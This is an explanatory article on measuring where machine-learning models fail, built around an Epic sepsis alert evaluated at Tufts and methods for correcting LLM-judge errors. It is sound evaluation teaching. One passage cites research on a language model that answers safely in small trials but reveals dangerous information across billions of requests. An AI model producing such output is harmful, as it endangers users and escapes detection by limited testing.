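# Measuring where a machine-learning model fails and where it is strong before and during high-stakes use

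## Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, carmakers use them to steer cars, and many people put questions to language models, which are programs that generate text. When a model's mistakes can hurt someone, people need to find out where it fails and where it can be trusted, both before it goes into use and for as long as it stays in use. Testers usually start by running the model on cases whose right answers they know and counting its right and wrong answers. A failure is an output or action that breaks a rule the testers fixed in advance, such as a missed case of a disease or a harmful answer. The error rate is the share of cases of a stated kind on which the model fails. Aggregate accuracy is the share of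 all test cases that the model gets right, regardless of their kind or how serious a mistake on them would be.

Aggregate accuracy is easy to compute and quote, but it can be high for a model that is close to useless. It can also be lower for a model that does some good than for no model at all, as with a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals use.

### A sepsis alert at three hospitals

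Sepsis is the body's runaway response to an infection, severe enough to damage organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An early warning would therefore be very useful. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software, offers the Epic Sepsis Model version 2 for this purpose. Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and an alert appears in the record when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the model as of August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary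 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested the model on 31,951 hospital stays at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine network around Boston, from mid-August to the end of October 2024. The model ran silently, so no clinician saw the scores and no alert could change the care that a patient got. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. A stay with sepsis counted as caught if the score reached 25 at some point in the eight hours before onset; a stay without sepsis counted as a false alert if the score reached 25 at any time. (Tuttle and colleagues also scored the predictions one by one, with much poorer results.) Counted by stays, the outcome fits in a two-by-two table:

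| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The figures in the sepsis column come from the preprint. Those in the "no sepsis" column are calculated from the published specificity, a rounded percentage, so the 3,832 may be off by about 15.

This table gives four quantities. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive (1,049 of 31,951, or 3.3%). Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags (650 of 1,049, or 62.0%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the model leaves unflagged (27,070 of 30,902, or 87.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (650 of 4,482, or 14.5%), which means about six false alerts for every true one. Readers new to the field tend to confuse sensitivity with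 positive predictive value because both have 650 as the numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by what the clinician knows at the time. Sensitivity is calculated among patients who turn out to have the disease, and nobody yet knows who they are when the alert fires. The clinician knows only that the model has flagged the patient, and positive predictive value is calculated among flagged patients.

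The model was right on 650 plus 27,070 of the 31,951 stays, an accuracy of 86.8%. A rule that never alerts would miss all 1,049 stays with sepsis but be right on the 30,902 without it. Its accuracy would be 96.7%, about ten points higher than the model's.

Switching the model off raises accuracy because it turns 650 right answers into wrong ones and 3,832 wrong answers into right ones. This happens whenever false alerts outnumber true alerts, that is, whenever the positive predictive value is below one half. Van Calster and colleagues note that the more lopsided the outcome, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk. If the Tufts sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would be more accurate than never alerting only in a hospital where more than one stay in six involved sepsis.

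Accuracy can mislead even more when the event is rarer. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study of Epic's separate model for children, which covered 166,943 emergency visits, 189 of them with sepsis. The model found 36% of the 189 cases, and its positive predictive value was 3%. (Epic objects that the study and the model use different criteria for sepsis.) Those figures imply an accuracy of about 98.6%, even though the model missed nearly two thirds of the children with sepsis. Never alerting would have scored 99.9%. The article also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that a child without an alert almost certainly has no sepsis, but the same is true of a child picked at random, because only about one visit in 880 involved sepsis.

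A single accuracy figure can mislead in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It counts all mistakes equally, although some do more harm than others. It averages over all cases, so it can hide a high error rate in particular kinds of case. It also leaves out mistakes that are too rare to appear in the test.

### Mistakes that differ in cost

Accuracy counts a missed sepsis case and a needless alert as equally bad, which hardly anyone on a ward would do. Suppose that a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alert. Measured in false alerts, the harm from the Tufts model's errors was then 399*w* + 3,832, and the harm from the silent rule's would have been 1,049*w*. The model is therefore better than no alert at all only if 650*w* is greater than 3,832, which means *w* must be above about 5.9. Anyone who judges the model by accuracy has assumed that *w* = 1, probably without noticing.

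*w* should measure what the alert adds, which is little if the doctors already know or if it comes too late to act on. So the fact that a life is worth far more than six interruptions doesn't quite settle whether *w* is above 5.9. Among the 650 caught cases at Tufts, the median warning was two hours. But Wong and colleagues found at four other health systems that, when the model caught a case, its alert typically came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture), with a median lead of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours depending on the site. False alerts also take up staff time, and staff who see six of them for each real case may stop looking at alerts. A *w* above 5.9 seems likely for sepsis, but that is a medical judgement that test data cannot provide.

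Van Calster and colleagues want that judgement made openly and in advance. Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on every woman with an estimated risk of 10% or more are accepting up to nine needless operations for each needed one, which amounts to valuing a needed operation at nine times the harm of a needless one. That ratio goes into a measure called net benefit:

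net benefit = (true positives ÷ all cases) − (false positives ÷ all cases) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the risk threshold, so that *t* = 0.10 gives false positives a weight of one ninth. Borrowing the one ninth for the Tufts table, purely as an illustration, gives the model a net benefit of about 0.007. In other words, a thousand stays yield the equivalent of seven true alerts free of any false ones. Never alerting scores exactly zero, and alerting on everybody scores about −0.075. The ranking by accuracy has turned over, on the same 31,951 stays.

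In the ADNEX data, the model's probabilities were too low, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, sensitivity improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. They call a measure "improper" if a model with the wrong probabilities can outscore one with the right probabilities. Accuracy is improper at every threshold except 50%, and few medical decisions use a threshold that high.

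### Mistakes that pile up in one kind of case

A slice is a subset of cases that can be described in words, such as patients under 34 or photographs taken in snow. Divide a test set into slices that don't overlap and together cover every case, and the overall error rate is a weighted average of theirs:

overall error = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*e*ₖ

Here *s* is a slice's share of all cases and *e* is the error rate within it. Most of the trouble with averages follows from this formula. Suppose we split the Tufts stays into those with sepsis and those without. Stays with sepsis have a share of 3.3% and an error rate of 38.0%, while stays without it have a share of 96.7% and an error rate of 12.4%. The products are 1.2 and 12.0 percentage points, which add up to the overall error of 13.2%. The patients the alert is meant to detect therefore contribute less than a tenth of the overall error.

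To illustrate this dilution with an invented example, suppose one slice holds 1% of all cases, and the model fails on 40% of that slice but only 2% of everything else. The slice adds just 0.4 points to an overall error of 2.4%, so a reader couldn't tell from the 97.6% accuracy that it exists. Now suppose the developers have two candidate updates. One eliminates the errors in the slice, which cuts overall error by 0.4 points. The other reduces the error everywhere else from 2% to 1.5%, which cuts overall error by almost 0.5 points. A team that chooses by accuracy would release the second update, even though the model would still fail on 40% of the slice.

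The pattern is common in medicine because the cases that matter most are often rare. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends on counting plasma cells. A classifier can do badly on the few plasma cells and still have high accuracy because it labels the many other cells correctly. A model may also fail on a group of cases that nobody thought to label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a chest X-ray model did worst on collapsed lungs that did not yet have a chest drain, the usual treatment.

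Splitting results by subgroup does not help much if the measure within each subgroup is still plain accuracy. The Tufts error rate, calculated from the published subgroup figures, is about 1.3% for patients under 34 and about 32% for those over 69, so the model looks much better on younger patients. But only 54 of the 7,647 stays in the younger group involved sepsis, and the model missed 35 of those 54. Among patients over 69, it raised many false alerts but caught two thirds of the sepsis cases. An error rate can be interpreted only when it is clear which cases are in the denominator, because this model does well across all young patients but misses most of those with sepsis.

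### Mistakes that the test never meets

The failures discussed so far are in the test data, where a more careful count would find them. Others are absent from the data. To discuss these, it helps to distinguish the sample, which is the set of cases the testers ran, from the operating distribution, which is the mix of cases the model meets in actual use. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction for language models between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a fixed public test) and accuracy over the broader universe of similar questions. The two accuracies can differ, and an evaluator has to calculate them differently.

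A model's accuracy can vary from place to place because the mix of patients varies. Wong and colleagues set the sepsis threshold separately at each of their four health systems so that the model caught 60% of cases everywhere. Accuracy, calculated from their figures for specificity and sepsis incidence, still ranged from roughly 82% at the University of Michigan to 95% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A hospital that treated either figure as a fixed property of the model would be misled about what to expect on its own wards.

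An accuracy figure can also mislead because a model handles far more requests in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that responds safely throughout a small trial, then reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. This can happen even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, about nine in ten tests of 10,000 requests drawn at random from the operating distribution will contain no instance of it. A service that answers ten million requests a day will produce about a hundred instances daily. When a test contains no instances, weighting mistakes by severity doesn't help, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight. Slicing the test data doesn't help either, because the relevant rows aren't there. Testers need more cases, better-chosen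 cases, or a way to infer beyond what they observed.

### What accuracy is still good for

Aggregate accuracy is still useful. Multiplying the overall error rate by the number of cases gives the expected number of mistakes, which someone staffing a review desk needs to know. Accuracy is also a fair way to compare two versions of a model on the same cases when all mistakes are about equally serious, and it uses every case in the sample, whereas a figure for a small slice may rest on a few dozen. A sudden drop in accuracy is an easy way to notice that something has broken, though a steady figure is weak evidence that nothing has. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers on draft NIST guidance that draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading AI models, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient". This is probably right for the general-purpose models in that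 study, but even "necessary" is too strong for a rare-event alarm, since the Tufts alert is ten points less accurate than never alerting and may well be worth having.

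## Deciding what counts as a failure and what is counted

Testers have to define a failure and the unit of analysis (the thing counted as one trial, such as a patient, a prediction or a conversation) before they can compute a sensitivity or an error rate. Before they see any results, they need to settle both definitions and decide how serious each kind of failure is, the time within which a predicted event must happen, how to sample cases, and what result would be good enough. A team that makes these choices afterwards can usually find a version of the test that its model passes, even when acting honestly.

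### The failure rule

Whether a model has missed a case of sepsis depends on the definition of sepsis, and the several official definitions identify different patients. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained the Epic model on their own patients and scored it on 198,494 later hospital visits under three definitions. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, gave 5,832 cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition gave 3,881, and the one behind Medicare's quality reporting gave 2,366.

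The researchers compared the results using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals this probability. In an invented example, three patients with sepsis score 40, 20 and 10, and two without it score 30 and 5. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. The AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing hospitals, but nobody can work out from it how many false alerts a ward will get.

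At Mass General Brigham, one model tested on one set of patients had an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the surveillance definition and 0.94 under Medicare's. Even small variations within Sepsis-3 can change the AUC enough to affect how models compare. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, the worst model tested had a higher AUC under one definition of onset than the best model had under another. A reader who found those two results in separate papers would rank the models in the wrong order. A higher AUC is also no reason to prefer a definition, since the definition may just select patients who are easier to identify.

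When hospitals apply Sepsis-3 to their records, a patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so septic patients whom nobody treated are not counted, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. If the model flags such a patient, the test records a false alert, although a hospital would want this kind of alert most. The rule also has to cover cases the model had no chance to predict. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 stays at Tufts because the model's first score arrived only at the onset of sepsis. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the score, but less so for judging how well the alert protects patients. Counting the 119 as misses would lower sensitivity from 62% to about 56%.

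### Counting stays or counting predictions

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a long stay can contain hundreds of predictions. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the Tufts data both by stay and by prediction. The earlier two-by-two table comes from their patient-level analysis, which counts a returning patient's stays separately. This analysis gives each stay one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and the highest at any time during the stay if not.

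The prediction-level analysis starts two hours after admission and repeats every hour. Each time, Tuttle and colleagues took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated the AUC and the other measures separately for each hour since admission, then averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more observations.

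The AUC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. When Tuttle and colleagues also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the prediction-level AUC dropped to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Much of the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 probably comes from choosing which score to test after learning the outcome. A doctor doesn't know at the time that a patient is in the last eight hours before sepsis. If the model raises an alert two days before onset and raises no more before onset, the patient-level analysis leaves out that alert instead of counting it as false. Patients with and without sepsis also have different amounts of time in which to reach a high score. The median stay was 6.8 days with sepsis and 4.7 hours without it.

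The length of time over which patients are scored can change the AUC a lot, even when the scores contain no information. If a random number generator replaced the model and produced a new score every 15 minutes, a patient with sepsis would get 32 scores in the eight-hour window, and a patient who goes home after 4.7 hours would get about 19. Each of these 51 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis would have the highest score with probability 32/51, giving an AUC of 0.63. Against patients who stay for three days without sepsis and get 288 scores each, the AUC would be 0.10. Successive scores from a real model resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but patients with more scores still tend to have higher maximums.

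The bias can run in either direction. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They randomly paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and cut off the first patient's record at the hour after admission when the second developed sepsis. This matching raised the AUC based on each patient's highest score, presumably because the uncut records of patients without sepsis were longer, the reverse of the situation at Tufts. Matching made little difference when they counted every hour as a separate prediction, which is the method they recommend for a model that monitors patients continually.

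Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early to count, and that muting then silences later alerts closer to onset. A hospital might still benefit from the early alert if it led a nurse to monitor the patient, but the analysis doesn't include that benefit.

The AUC of 0.62 does not show that the 0.86 was wrong. At Mass General Brigham the corresponding figures under Sepsis-3 were 0.84 and 0.89, a much smaller gap. Researchers there had trained the model locally, whereas Tufts used Epic's general version. The Tufts method also compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after admission, so pooling all the hours would give the model credit for that timing.

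Tuttle and colleagues have reservations about both analyses. They consider the patient-level sensitivity and specificity meaningful separately, but the two cover different lengths of time, so the AUC that combines them does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes. The prediction-level figures avoid this problem but depend on the chosen windows and are harder to interpret clinically. Tuttle and colleagues want studies to report prediction-level results more routinely alongside patient-level ones.

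The time window can matter as much as the unit. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) trained sepsis models on one Danish dataset using four versions of the prediction task, in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*. The best AUC was 0.906 when the task was to recognise sepsis a fixed time before onset, but 0.756 when the model had to make repeated predictions throughout the stay. The repeated predictions also raised the number of negative examples for every positive one from 15 to 750. To use the higher-scoring model as tested, a nurse would need to know when sepsis was going to start. Lauritsen and colleagues conclude that the way they framed its task leaves that model with little or no clinical value.

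Testers also have to decide which events count as caught by an alert. For warnings of low blood pressure during surgery, *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) points out that if every episode that occurs during an alert counts as caught, an alert that is always on catches them all.

The same problem arises with language models, which generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied monitors that should warn before a model gets stuck repeating itself. Testers usually give each response the highest score that any of its tokens received, much like the patient-level analysis at Tufts. A rule that fires only when a response reaches the length limit has an almost perfect AUC under this scoring, because every response stuck in a loop runs to the limit, but it can never warn of a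 loop in advance. Among trained monitors with practically equal AUCs, one flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the others did.

De Negri and colleagues mark the token where the failure starts and count alarms before and after it separately. They set each monitor's threshold beforehand, on separate data, to limit the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm. In their main results, the limit is 5%.

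### Putting a cost on each failure

The number of false alerts for each true one is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At Tufts, this is six at the patient level, as already mentioned, and 24 (0.96 ÷ 0.04) at the prediction level. Suppose a hospital had decided in advance to accept up to ten false alerts for each true one. At the same alert threshold of 25, the model would pass if the hospital counted patients and fail if it counted predictions.

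A "false alert" means different things at the patient and prediction levels. At the patient level, it is a patient without sepsis whom the model flagged at least once. At the prediction level, it is a single hourly check at which the model flagged someone who did not develop sepsis in the next eight hours. Similarly, several true alerts at the prediction level may all concern one patient. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, it creates work roughly once per patient, so the hospital should count patients. If each alert brings a nurse to the bedside, the prediction-level count is closer to the real workload. The limit of ten only makes sense once the hospital has specified which of these responses an alert triggers.

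Many models can fail in more than two ways, so testers sort failures into severity classes and give each class a cost. The cost-weighted error is then

cost per case = (*c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*f*ₖ) ÷ *n*

where *f* is the number of failures in a class, *c* is the cost of one such failure and *n* is the number of cases tested. The table below gives invented results for two language models that each answered 10,000 questions about medicines.

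| | Dangerous answers (cost 1,000) | Harmful but treatable (cost 50) | Nuisances (cost 1) | All failures | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 20 | 300 | 322 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 6 | 10 | 100 | 116 | 0.66 |

Model B fails about a third as often as Model A but does twice as much harm. The weight of 1,000 for a dangerous answer is debatable, but with the other weights held fixed, Model A does less harm whenever a dangerous answer is more than 175 times as bad as a nuisance. People can therefore agree on which model to choose without agreeing on the exact weight.

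A drawback of a weighted sum is that enough avoided nuisances can make up for a death. Aviation regulators instead set a separate limit for each severity class, with stricter limits for worse consequences. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a limit of once per thousand flight hours for failures that cause only slight discomfort or a little extra work for the crew. It seems sensible to set firm limits on the worst failures and use a weighted sum for the rest.

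The AUC ignores how serious a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so it is a poor basis for choosing between models. *Partial VOROS* (2025) re-examines three scores that warn of a patient's deterioration, using results from 362,926 stays at seven Connecticut hospitals. The scores' curves of sensitivity against false-positive rate cross, so the best choice depends on the relative seriousness of the two errors and on how many alerts the staff can handle. An earlier analysis had rated one score, NEWS, the best overall. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses sepsis data from NewYork-Presbyterian to show that, when staff capacity is limited, a model with a higher AUC can make the whole warning system less effective.

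### Drawing the cases

The simplest plan is to draw cases at random from actual use. Each case has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in use without adjustment. The estimate applies only to the period sampled. The Tufts data, for example, run from August to October and include no winter. When the important cases are rare, a random sample must also be large to include enough of them. At the Tufts prevalence, a thousand random stays would contain about 33 with sepsis, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity.

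Testers can instead enrich the sample by drawing more of the rare cases. If they draw at random within the sepsis group and within the group without it, sensitivity and specificity stay correct on average, but positive predictive value does not. With the Tufts sensitivity and specificity, a test set in which half the patients had sepsis would show a positive predictive value of about 83%, because it would contain far too few patients without sepsis, the only ones who can set off a false alert. Weighting the two groups by their real shares brings the figure back to 14.5%.

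The same correction works for an overall error rate. The formula is the earlier weighted average over slices, except that each slice's share comes from actual use instead of the test set:

error rate in use = *W*₁(*f*₁ ÷ *n*₁) + *W*₂(*f*₂ ÷ *n*₂) + … + *W*ₖ(*f*ₖ ÷ *n*ₖ)

where *W* is a slice's share of cases in actual use, *n* is the number tested from it and *f* is the number of failures among them. As an invented example, suppose doctors order a blood culture in 5% of stays. The testers draw 500 of those stays and 500 others, and find 60 failures among the first 500 and 5 among the rest. The raw error rate is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. The reweighted rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.55%.

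Enrichment gives a much better estimate for the rare group, but it can make the overall estimate less stable. In the example, one more failure among stays with a culture would raise the overall rate by 0.01 points, while one more among the other stays would raise it by 0.19 points. In a simple random sample of 1,000, any extra failure would raise it by 0.1 points. Reweighting also can't help with a group that the testers never sampled or whose share in use they don't know.

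Convenience sets usually have both problems. They consist of cases that happen to be at hand, such as a public benchmark, old records from one cooperative hospital, or conversations that users complained about. They can be very good for finding failures, and a set of complaints may turn up more failures per hour of work than any random sample. But nobody knows how likely each case was to be included, so testers can't weight the cases to estimate the failure rate in use. A random sample can develop the same problems if testers drop cases with missing or awkward data.

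### Setting the pass mark

An acceptance criterion should name the measure, the unit and time window, the limit, and how sure the testers must be that the model is within the limit. The required confidence can change whether a model passes. The model missed 38.0% of the stays with sepsis at Tufts, so a hospital with a hypothetical limit of 40% might pass it. But the upper bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, is about 40.5% at 95% confidence by the usual approximation. A criterion that required the upper bound to be below 40% would fail the model. The criterion also needs a limit on false alerts, since a model can avoid every miss by flagging everyone. Do and colleagues describe a competition for paediatric sepsis models that ranked the entries by sensitivity at a fixed maximum false-positive rate.

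The limit itself should come from the harm that the whole system could do. Pai shows how to derive one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes images, a neural network looks for the sign in each, and further software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety analysis allows a failure to confirm the sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Seven or more misses in 12 images make a failure, so if the network misses each image independently with probability *p*,

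probability of failure = the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be part of a system that overlooks it once in 20,000 operations.

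This depends heavily on the misses being independent, which Pai acknowledges they are not. The images come from one camera a moment apart, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means the system fails in one operation out of ten, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai argues that the formula is still good enough for setting the requirement, but that testers can't use it to show that the finished system meets the requirement. For that they need to test on real sequences of images and treat each approach to a sign, rather than each image, as the unit of analysis.

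Even a failure of the whole warning system need not cause harm, because the pilots are supposed to see the sign for themselves. The probability that both miss it is the probability that the system misses it, multiplied by the probability that the pilots miss it when the system has. The pilots may well be more likely than usual to miss a sign that the system has missed, because fog hides it from both the camera and the crew. Similarly, doctors may be more likely to miss sepsis when a model has missed it, because unusual symptoms can make it hard for both to recognise.

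## Correcting for errors in the labels and in automated judges

To count failures, a person or a program has to mark each output as acceptable or not, and either can make mistakes. The measured error rate therefore depends on the marker's errors as well as the model's. This matters most when failures are rare, because even a few acceptable outputs per hundred wrongly marked as failures can outnumber the real failures.

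The sepsis results from Tufts, where the model caught 62% of the 1,049 recorded cases, could change a lot for this reason. If, hypothetically, the labels wrongly recorded sepsis in 1% of the stays without it, about 312 of the 1,049 cases would be false. If the model raised alerts on those stays as often as on other stays without sepsis, it would have caught about 611 of the 737 real cases, a sensitivity of 83%. The label errors would then have raised the apparent miss rate from 17% to 38%.

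Language models produce more outputs than people can read, so testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the outputs. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that these judges, especially small models, tend to mark answers as correct when uncertain, and that some accept empty replies such as "Yes" and "Sure". A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions or the position of an answer. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most testers either treat the verdicts as correct or adjust them using rules of thumb.

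### Working back from flags to failures

A judge that looks for failures has a sensitivity (*Se*) and a specificity (*Sp*), just like a sepsis alert, except that the positive cases are failures. If the true failure rate is *e*, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

*p* = *Se* × *e* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the real failures it catches and the second is its false flags. Solving for *e* gives

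*e* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge does better than chance, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

In an invented example, a judge flags 5% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected failure rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or about 2.6%. In a thousand outputs, the judge correctly flags about 21 of the 26 failures and wrongly flags about 29 of the 974 acceptable outputs. More than half of its flags are therefore wrong, despite its 97% specificity.

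If the specificity is really 95%, the numerator and the estimate are both zero, and all the flags could be false. Testers would have trouble telling 95% from 97%, because if people check 200 acceptable outputs, the margin of error on a specificity of 97% is about 2.4 points either way. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 3.0%.

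Many papers define sensitivity for correct answers instead of failures, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulate a judge with a "sensitivity" of 90% and a "specificity" of 70%. For detecting failures, that judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Swapping sensitivity and specificity in the invented example would give a failure rate of about −19%. All the figures below are for detecting failures.

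The raw share of flags overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below (1 − *Sp*) ÷ (2 − *Se* − *Sp*) and understates it when the true rate is above that. This threshold is 25% for the judge that Lee and colleagues simulate and about 13% in the invented example. High-stakes systems should fail far less often than either, so an uncorrected judge will usually make them look worse than they are.

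### Adding a small human-marked sample

Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people mark some outputs that the judge has also marked. The correction inherits the uncertainty of those estimates. Its variance (the square of the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *e*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − *e*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

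where *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge marked, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-marked sample. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. A judge close to chance makes the denominator tiny, which magnifies everything above it.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets of outputs without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average gap between human and judge on the small one:

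*e* = judge's flag rate on the large set + (human failure rate − judge's flag rate) on the small set

If people marked *m* outputs drawn at random, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (*d* − *b*²) ÷ *m*

where *d* is the share of outputs on which human and judge disagree and *b* is the difference between the judge's flag rate and the true failure rate. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

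*e* = human failure rate on the small set + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large set − judge's flag rate on the small set)

The estimate is plain PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human marks when λ = 0. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones.

The table below applies these formulas to the invented judge, assuming that it marks 100,000 outputs and people mark another 1,000.

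| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.75 |
| PPI | 0.59 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (about 0.4) | 0.42 |

The correction and plain PPI both give less precise estimates than the human marks alone. PPI++ does better, but it is only about as precise as using 1,450 human marks alone, so the judge's 100,000 marks help about as much as 450 more human marks would.

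The three methods keep this order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the correction whenever the judge is imperfect but beats chance, and that for yes-or-no marks no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The proof assumes that people mark a random sample of the outputs that the judge marks. Lee and colleagues drop this assumption and show that if failures are more common in the human-marked set than in the test set, PPI is biased, while the correction stays accurate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

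Testers looking for rare failures often want such an enriched set. But its failures may be unusually easy for the judge to detect, which would also bias the correction. When testers know how likely each output was to enter the human-marked set, using those probabilities to reweight the set seems safer than assuming that the judge behaves the same everywhere.

### How LLM judges have performed

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 judge-marked outputs and 200 human-marked ones. The 95% confidence intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true value, while those around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Correction removed most of the bias, but the corrected estimate was no more precise than the same number of human marks used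 alone for any of the seven judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate was more precise than the human marks alone for one judge.

Their condition for beating human marks is hard to meet when failures are rare, because the judge has to be wrong less often, roughly, than the model it marks. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited outputs to mark, both must be about 85% when half the outputs are failures, but 99% when one in a hundred is.

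Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Two automated judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, graded the answers, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes (fewer than 50 per comparison) to correct the judges' scores. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the 90% interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals from the sensitivity and specificity correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, too wide to be of much use.

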